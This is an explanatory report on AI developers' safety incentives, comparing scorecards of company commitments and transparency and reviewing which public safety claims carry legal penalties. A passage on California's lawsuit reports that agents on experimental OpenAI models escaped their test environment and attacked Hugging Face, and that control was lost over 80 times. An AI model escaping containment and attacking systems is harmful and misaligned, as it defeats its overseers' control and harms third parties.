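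Supporters of paying teachers according to test scores expected it to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise neglect quality if it is harder to measure than quantity.

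In the main version of the model, how burdensome an employee finds the work depends on the total attention they give to all tasks, so increasing the reward for one task draws some attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. Sometimes the best contract pays a fixed wage regardless of measured performance.

Suppose six people on a ten-person safety team write research papers and public reports, while the other four work internally, looking for problems in training data and investigating strange model behaviour. If only the public work brings praise, a manager may move three of the four to it. The team then appears from outside to have improved, although only one person is left on internal checks. If the company instead hires ten more people, it can expand both kinds of work. A journalist or funder who sees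 a rise in publications should therefore ask what happened to the internal work.

Explanations for users have the same problem. If customers pay most for short, simple explanations, as in the experiment with financial advisers, a company may improve their wording long before it improves their accuracy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks and other tasks into separate jobs. They also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities when it can't measure the important task. A developer could, for example, protect its internal evaluators from publication targets or forbid a release until they have finished. The comparison with employment is limited because nobody controls how the public distributes its praise, whereas an employer can change a badly designed contract.

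### The argument for a race to the top

TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024) describes chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that the way Anthropic competes can set off a "race to the top", raising safety standards across the industry. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gives a commercial reason, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" A Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales".

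In the example of the two developers, even the indifferent company does real safety work once the reward reaches 70, and neither company has to change its values. For this to work, buyers must be able to recognise safer products, and the quality they pay for must be the one that prevents the harm.

Daniela Amodei's argument is most convincing when an unsafe product harms the customer. A bank whose AI system leaks account details has good reason to change suppliers. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Some customers will care about that too, but there is little reason to expect their purchases to reflect the full danger. Competition should therefore improve reliability and data security more than it reduces the catastrophic risks that Anthropic often discusses.

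Safety frameworks have spread to at least a dozen companies, which is reasonable evidence that developers copy one another but weaker evidence that they copy the expensive parts. Large developers mostly score in the middle of published scorecards, which suggests that they are trying to keep up with one another more than to lead. Some have also withdrawn earlier pledges.

Competition also increases what a company loses by delaying. If the reward rises from 50 to 70 while the loss from delaying rises from 60 to 110, even the careful company releases its model. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) covers Amodei's difficulty in balancing safety against commercial pressure. According to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that its models might develop too quickly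 for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The race to the top depends on the reward for safety growing faster than the reward for speed, and there is no good evidence yet that it has.

### The argument that reputation work replaces substance

Others think that reputation work tends to crowd out substantive safety work. Elsayed writes that "AI washing replaces substantive innovation with symbolic adoption", and counts empty ethics pledges as AI washing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the company's safety branding with weakened commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. One of its questions to employees is "In which worlds would you expect to regret working for Anthropic on capabilities?" This is useful to ask before taking a job, because answering it requires naming evidence that would count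 against the company.

Suppose that, in the invented example, people give a company the full reward of 50 just for publishing principles. The careful company gains 49 by publishing. If it also delays its release, it earns no further credit and loses a net 30, which leaves a gain of 19. So it publishes and does not delay. Praise that is given too easily can therefore stop a company from doing safety work that it cares about and would otherwise have done.

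The possible effect on legislation makes publishing even more attractive. A law that forced the delay would cost the indifferent company 60, so principles that lower the chance of such a law by just two percentage points save it 1.2 on average, and they cost 1 to publish. A company might therefore publish principles to discourage regulation without expecting much success. Critics can be right about that motive even if the principles hardly influence lawmakers.

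Anthropic fits this account only partly. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that no AI lab has pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator, similar to the one for American aviation, that would screen advanced models before release. The Forum post's complaint could still be true, since a company can support a law in public while asking for weaker provisions.

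Some critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation, while others think it wants regulation for selfish reasons. According to Briefly, Anthropic has been accused of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve the industry, or one company in it, at the public's expense.

It is more useful to look at a particular bill, the changes the company requested, and who would pay for them than at general statements for or against regulation, which won't settle this disagreement. Support for a rule that would delay the company's own most profitable model is much better evidence than support for a rule it already meets, which requires little of it.

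### The argument that warnings are marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this kind of warning "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing "We have built a bomb" and then offering selected customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a technology insider similarly charges that Anthropic's warnings are hype designed to help it corner the market.

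Altman, who runs a direct competitor, conceded that some of the safety concerns are real. His company, OpenAI, had also once withheld a model as too dangerous to release in full. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages during the year. Jack Clark, who made the public case for that decision, later co-founded Anthropic.

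Still, the simple example leaves out Altman's point that a warning can persuade people that a company's product is exceptionally powerful, as well as that the company is responsible. A company indifferent to safety would like the first effect just as much as a careful one would.

Limited access can also reduce what a company loses by delaying a release. As DGI's *The Deferral Trap* explains, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before similar abilities spread. If such an arrangement recovered 35 of the 60 lost to a delay, through sales or useful relationships, even the indifferent company would hold back its model for a reward of 50. A partial release is therefore weaker evidence of motive than withholding the model entirely, but it is still substantive because it changes who can use the model.

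A warning can be both good advertising and true. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Calling the announcement marketing does not settle whether they exist, which the makers of the software can check.

The usual reply to the marketing charge is that frightening people is a poor way to sell things. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares Anthropic with airlines, which learned to keep danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flying and even maintenance work. Pan Am promoted its security in the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

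Anthropic has run a television advertisement that included a burning house, rows of tombstones and the question "Can AI be trusted?" Gioino argues that such images make the whole industry look dangerous, including Anthropic. Amodei instead attributes public hostility to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. The comparison with airlines is suggestive but does not measure the effect of Anthropic's warnings, and American concern about AI had already reached its present level by the summer of 2023.

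Gioino also thinks the warnings reassure engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, who see them as a sign of diligence. This partly supports Altman. A company that sells mainly to businesses could lose some public goodwill and still benefit overall.

The political risks are easier to see. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic has warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. It also says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone who spends trillions on something "powerful enough to scare people" should expect the government to take an interest.

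But not all of Anthropic's political trouble comes from its warnings. The Pentagon dispute was about limits on how the military could use its models. Export controls followed a disagreement over a security vulnerability, which Anthropic considered less serious than the White House did, according to Axios. That position does not fit well with a general strategy of exaggerating danger, although any seller has a reason to play down a flaw in its own product.

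The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus partly reflect its legal duty to disclose risks, but that duty probably does not explain all of them. Ortutay reports that SpaceX's risk factors take up 38 pages, less than half the length of Anthropic's. In their letter in the filing, Anthropic's founders also use AI's dangers to promote the company, saying that they founded it largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

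A company that doesn't care about the danger benefits from warning about it only if the warning gains more from buyers, recruits and investors than it loses among the public and politicians. Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to tell whether its warnings do. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is critical of the company but stops short of calling its warnings marketing, on the grounds that a timeline cannot show intentions. Readers can still use one to check whether the company's later decisions were consistent with the danger it described.

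## Turning public commitments into criteria and reading the scorecards

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and protecting children. It was hard to say whether a company had kept these promises. For example, a company might cite a donation to a charity, filtered training data or a minimum age for users as evidence that it protected children.

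*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence up to 31 December 2024. For child protection, the criteria were that a company work with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, and that it design services or release tools that make it harder to exploit children with AI. Funding outside research did not count. Readers who would choose different criteria can see these and dispute them.

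A promise also has to specify which models it covers. The first seven companies made commitments covering models more powerful than any then available. When eight more signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company could use either wording to argue that a particular release fell outside its promise. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model or system at the end of 2024, which at least applied the same rule to every company.

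### One commitment worked through

The third commitment covers the security of model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so their security matters to the public as well as the company. Wang and colleagues split the commitment into three promises and wrote a criterion for each.

| Promise | What counts | What does not count | Companies with public evidence |
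| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | Security controls that specifically protect the weights | General good practice in cloud or computer security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | A programme that covers the company's own models or AI services | Selling such a service to clients | Anthropic |
| Limit access to staff whose job requires it | Access limits specific to the weights | Limits on access to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

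The scores depend heavily on what the criteria exclude. Inflection restricted access to its data and code, and Cohere to its cloud infrastructure, but neither mentioned weights, so neither got the third point. IBM and Nvidia sell security services but did not clearly state that they used them when training their own models.

Even criteria this detailed leave room for judgement. Google got its point for access controls that, according to its own document on protecting production services, admit only necessary personnel. The researchers' stated reason for awarding it does not mention weights either, and the evidence looks rather similar to what they rejected for Cohere.

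The same three criteria apply to a more recent document, Anthropic's public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which it last updated on 23 July 2026. Wang and colleagues had praised an earlier Anthropic page of this kind for matching every commitment to an action. The current page is organised by theme and lists the related commitments under each one, so readers have to do more of the matching themselves.

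Anthropic discloses enough for a yes on the secure environment criterion. It writes that it protects its models with multifactor authentication and two-party controls, which require a second person's involvement. It also refers readers to its Frontier Compliance Framework for how it protects model weights.

Anthropic does not mention an insider-threat programme on the page, so someone using only this page has to answer no. But the researchers found their evidence for this indicator in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, so the omission does not show that Anthropic has closed the programme. The sensible next step is to read the current versions of that policy and the compliance framework.

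The third indicator is harder to score. Anthropic describes "explicit per-user access validation", meaning it checks each person's access, but it does not say that access depends on what the person's job requires. A generous scorer would answer yes, but no is more consistent with the original study, in which Anthropic missed this point because its description of access tools did not specifically mention weights.

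Anthropic therefore gets one clear yes from the page alone, compared with two from the researchers' wider search. Checking a single page is quick but can easily understate what a company does.

### What a zero means

In the White House study, a zero means the researchers found no public document from the company that met the criterion. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. That is fair, but the scoring is also harsh because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security and may have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government.

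IBM scored zero on all three weight-security indicators. A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* credited eight of 13 developers, including IBM, with disclosing how they prevent theft of their models. IBM missed only one of the five indicators in that group, and every other company missed that one too. Some companies made these disclosures because the researchers behind the index asked for them. The scores don't show whether IBM improved its security in the meantime or just answered a question that it had not answered before.

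An outsider still has reason to ask a company about a zero score. At least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so companies can evidently publish something useful on the subject. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough about theft prevention to earn the point in the transparency index. A large customer can also request the details in confidence, and a refusal then is more worrying than missing public information.

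A company could also score a yes despite contradictory behaviour, because Wang and colleagues gave it credit for the constructive part. Meta got the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What the White House scores show

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

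Weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Both figures count Palantir as a zero. The full table of scores gives Palantir all three points by default, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of zeros to ten. Neither treatment is very satisfactory, because a company cannot keep or break a promise that does not apply to it.

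The same problem inflates the scores for watermarking, which means marking AI-made content so that people can identify it. The average score was 92%, but many companies got full marks because their models did not produce sound or images. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the full table are for things it doesn't do.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, then the whole team discussed the other 117. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the agreement is decent but the scores are not precise. One point separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and one more separates Anthropic from Google. The order also depends on the weighting. Public reporting counts for more than three times as much as outside reporting of flaws because it has seven indicators rather than two.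 If all eight commitments count equally, Microsoft overtakes Google.

Some indicators don't distinguish between companies. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to sell the models. All 16 also got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The standard for sharing information with the government was more demanding and is more informative about a company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

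The study's largest gap is that it does not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Two of Meta's points, for climate research and AI education, rest on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for child protection rests on one from 2019. These activities may well be worthwhile, but they began before any company made the commitments. A high score shows that a company's public account is consistent with its commitments, but not that the commitments changed its conduct.

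Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Governments should state precisely what each commitment requires and what evidence would satisfy it. They should tailor the commitments to what each company does, so that a company without its own models does not promise to protect model weights. Companies should publish evidence that outsiders can verify, for instance in a report six months after signing. Such a report would be most useful if it also described what the company was doing before it signed.

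### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses 100 indicators to measure whether a developer publishes specific facts about the resources behind its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The indicators do not measure whether those facts are reassuring. For example, IBM got a point for estimating that its Granite 3 model cost $10 million to build, and it would have got the same point for a much larger figure.

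IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and many of the new ones are stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in very broad terms, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

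The group of companies changed too. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell by about five or six points on average, roughly a third of the overall drop. Seven of them declined, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved.

Changes in specific disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the averages are, because changes in the scoring cannot explain them. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the size of its training data, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. Meta went from giving the type and number of chips it used for training to giving only the type.

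The December 2025 edition is the latest that Stanford CRFM lists. It scores the flagship models of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. The scores are still useful for learning about a company's habits, but a buyer should recheck the most important indicators in the documents for the model on offer.

### Do incentives explain the transparency scores?

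The four companies that sell only to businesses also lead on the index as a whole, averaging 68 points, more than twice the average of the rest. The index's researchers suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, and so want to know more about it.

All four of these companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. A fairer comparison is with the other three companies that wrote their own reports, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which averaged 36. The gap is still 32 points, so who wrote the report does not explain all of it.

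However, the gap comes entirely from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored 39, slightly below Google. The other three may be more open because their customers demand it, or because they are not competing to build the most powerful models and so have fewer secrets to protect. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and its type of customer is unlikely to explain such a fast change.

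*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes large developers' middling scores to incentives, as they want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from being highly transparent. Of the five developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI ranked fourth to seventh, and Meta ranked ninth.

The explanation doesn't fit Meta very well. Meta wrote its own report, lost 29 points in a year and finished just behind DeepSeek, which had not written one. The middling scores also have a simpler explanation. Large developers disclose little about training data and computing power, where they face copyright lawsuits and want to protect trade secrets. They do better on usage policies and similar documents, which they have plenty of staff to write. Together, these strong and weak areas could produce a middling score even if nobody at the company cared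 about the ranking.

Companies do react to their scores, though. After seeing their draft results, they gained nearly ten points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures. AI21 Labs, which finished third, gained the most, at 19 points. This suggests that fear of finishing near the bottom was not the main motive, since the companies closest to the bottom would then probably have gained the most.

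### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, including answers to a survey it sent the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

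Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C− for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of AI systems advanced enough to threaten humanity. The reviewers criticised several leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

A panel can consider conduct that contradicts a company's documents. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute notes that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which limits what people can say against the company. A scorer who accepts only the company's published documents would probably miss this. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or work out how they reached a result.

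The institute also campaigns, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of its reviewers are active in the same debates. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute names all its reviewers, but readers who disagree with its view of the danger have reason to discount the existential-safety grades. They have much less reason to doubt its finding that DeepSeek has published no safety framework, because anyone can check that.

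Some grades also depend on values. The panel treated the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm, but a defence ministry choosing a supplier would presumably disagree.

### Comparing the rankings

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, 16 companies | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*: score out of 100, 13 companies | Future of Life Institute: overall place, 9 companies |
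| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80%, 2nd | 46, 4th | 1st |
| OpenAI | 83%, 1st | 35, 7th | 2nd |
| Google | 77%, 3rd | 41, 5th | 3rd |
| Meta | 67%, joint 5th | 31, 9th | 4th |
| Amazon | 67%, joint 5th | 39, 6th | Not graded |
| IBM | 53%, 7th | 95, 1st | Not graded |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | 26, 10th | 6th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14, joint last | 7th |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 32, 8th | 8th |
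| Mistral | Did not sign | 18, 11th | 9th |

OpenAI's results differ between the two scorecards because they measure different things. The White House indicators cover several things that OpenAI does and documents, such as sharing information with the government and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But 34 of the 100 transparency indicators concern data, computing power and the other resources behind a model, and OpenAI got at most three of those points. That weakness would matter a lot to a publisher worried about copyright, while a hospital testing a chatbot might care more about OpenAI's published risk evaluations.

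IBM, by contrast, discloses almost everything about how it builds its models, yet it had no public evidence on weight security at the end of 2024. This is partly because anyone can download the weights of its flagship model, so IBM has to protect them only until release. A zero on weight security is therefore less alarming for IBM than for a company whose safeguards depend on keeping its weights secret.

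Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all three rankings. Meta comes last of the four each time, while the order of the other three varies. Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking, in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Both draw heavily on documents that the companies publish, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. DeepSeek's position differs the most between the two. It is fourth of the eight for transparency, helped by its disclosures about computing power and its freely available weights, but seventh for safety.

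Scorecards can disagree about the same programme. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues gave the company both available points for it, while the transparency index gave none because Anthropic had not disclosed key terms. Both teams wanted some public information about how the bounty worked but disagreed about how much was enough. Reading the reasons for the two scores is better than averaging them.

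### How a score can rise while conduct stays the same

In the White House study, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming because they took part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce had run two external exercises but got no point, because it published too little for the researchers to judge them. IBM had hired an outside company to test its model and missed the point for a similar reason. Salesforce and IBM could improve their scores by publishing a few more paragraphs about these tests.

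Writing matters even more in the transparency index. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other resources, only companies that prepared their own reports got a point. Some of that information, such as an organisation chart, is unlikely to be public otherwise. The researchers also supplied sample answers, and IBM followed their format in almost every disclosure. IBM's information is still useful to customers, although publishing details such as a model's cost does not change the model itself.

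The companies that cooperated also seem to have been somewhat more open to begin with, so effort is not the whole explanation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares the companies on six indicators that depend on things anyone could find, such as downloadable weights and a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

The Future of Life Institute offers each company advice on raising its grade "with relatively modest effort". It advises several companies to publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Other recommendations would change how companies make decisions. For example, it recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's internal safety advisers. When a company's grade rises, it is worth checking which kind of advice the company followed.

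### Writing new indicators

Someone who needs an answer about one company can write a short set of indicators in an afternoon. The published scorecards suggest the following method:

1. Copy the exact words of the commitment, with its date and the models it covers.
2. Separate it into single actions. A promise to "test models and share the results" needs at least two indicators.
3. Decide what will count and what won't before looking at the company's evidence. Otherwise it is tempting to fit the criterion to whatever the company has done.
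4. Have two people score the evidence separately, and record the source and the sentence that each answer rests on.
5. Give a reason for every no. The evidence may be missing, it may contradict the promise, or the promise may not apply to the company, in which case the indicator should be left out of the total.
6. Note when the practice began, so that work older than the promise does not pass for a result of it.

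How much a "yes" shows depends on how the criterion is worded. A company could easily satisfy "The company uses external red-teaming" with a single event, without changing anything. A better indicator would be "Before releasing this model, the company gave named outside testers access to it, and published what they found and what it changed as a result." To meet this honestly, the company has to point to a change in the model or its safeguards, or admit that it made none.

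## Which public statements carry a legal penalty if false

A developer can make the same promise in an advertisement, a safety framework and a share prospectus, and risk very different penalties if it is false. Suppose a company falsely claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and gains 50 by doing so, in the units of the earlier example. If nobody can punish the company, it keeps the 50. If there is a one-in-five chance that a regulator finds out and fines it, the company loses on average by lying once the fine exceeds 250. An honest company has much less to fear from the same fine. A claim that can be punished if false is therefore more likely to be true than the same claim in a blog post, and a lawyer has probably checked its wording.

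The main laws are consumer-protection law, securities law, the EU's AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The table lists documents roughly from least to most exposed to legal penalties.

| Document | Main law | Who can enforce it | What the company risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | Consumer-protection law, if the pledge misleads customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Often only its reputation |
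| Advertisement, website or blog post | Consumer-protection law | FTC, state attorneys general, some private plaintiffs | Court orders, and in many states a penalty for each violation |
| Large developer's safety framework or model card | SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Documents the AI Act requires | AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
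| Registration statement for a share sale | Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | Damages and penalties, and prosecution for deliberate fraud |

### Consumer-protection law and the suits against OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company believed it. In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC said the company lacked evidence for this. The settlement restricted future claims but included no fine, which is typical of a first case under this general ban. Breaking such an order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

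States have their own versions of this law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

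The states also use OpenAI's responsible-AI record against it. They describe a façade of safety that includes its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. So even a pledge that carries no penalty can later be used as evidence that a company misled its customers.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

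OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. In its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and asked for policies that cover the whole industry. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. That could weaken the case for ordering further changes, but it would not excuse earlier deception. The states doubt that the newer version is any safer.

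The eight suits were still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims, and they could disagree. The financial threat is credible because in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims by nearly every state.

Specific promises are easier to challenge in court than general ones. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint quotes both OpenAI's declaration that safety is "core to our mission" and a LinkedIn advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". A court can examine whether the protections were always on. The declaration is harder to prove false, and courts often dismiss such language as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

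California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July hacking incident in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure testing and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

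Authorities can also use legal powers to obtain information that companies have not volunteered. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

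### What SB 53 adds

The title page of California's complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention the newer SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving the government ways to check.

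The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have used, or plan to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so they have a legal duty to follow their own policy.

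The law also forbids a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. These bans aren't limited to official documents, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview.

However, the law is narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack. A false claim about bias, privacy or the accuracy of an explanation would normally fall outside the law. The ban also exempts false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

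Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that the law counts as large, so one fine is unlikely to deter a profitable lie. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The last change may help explain a gap that appeared in July. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, calls the omission a mistake.

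An earlier dispute concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog claimed the release violated SB 53, and that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could not sue for the penalty.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Federal legislation could override all three. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating AI-model development, though nobody has formally introduced it.

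### Securities filings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement for a public share sale if, when it took effect, it contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The rule is especially strict because investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

A company's statements to investors, including those in interviews and blog posts, come under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues under the rule has to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can also bring its own cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

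Leaving a risk out of a filing can carry as heavy a penalty as misstating one, so the long list of warnings in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of its priorities. Statements of present fact, such as who elects the board or which safeguards are in place, are more useful because the company gains no legal protection by exaggerating them.

Securities law protects investors, not users, so a false safety claim can violate it only if a reasonable investor would have cared about the claim. Vague ethical language often fails that test. In 2019 a US appeals court rejected a suit by investors who said the insurer Cigna's code of ethics had misled them, partly because the court considered the code's general statements about integrity to be puffery. Courts would probably treat many published AI principles the same way.

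### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, so the penalties have had little time to influence behaviour. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

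A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than a single penalty under SB 53. The Commission can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

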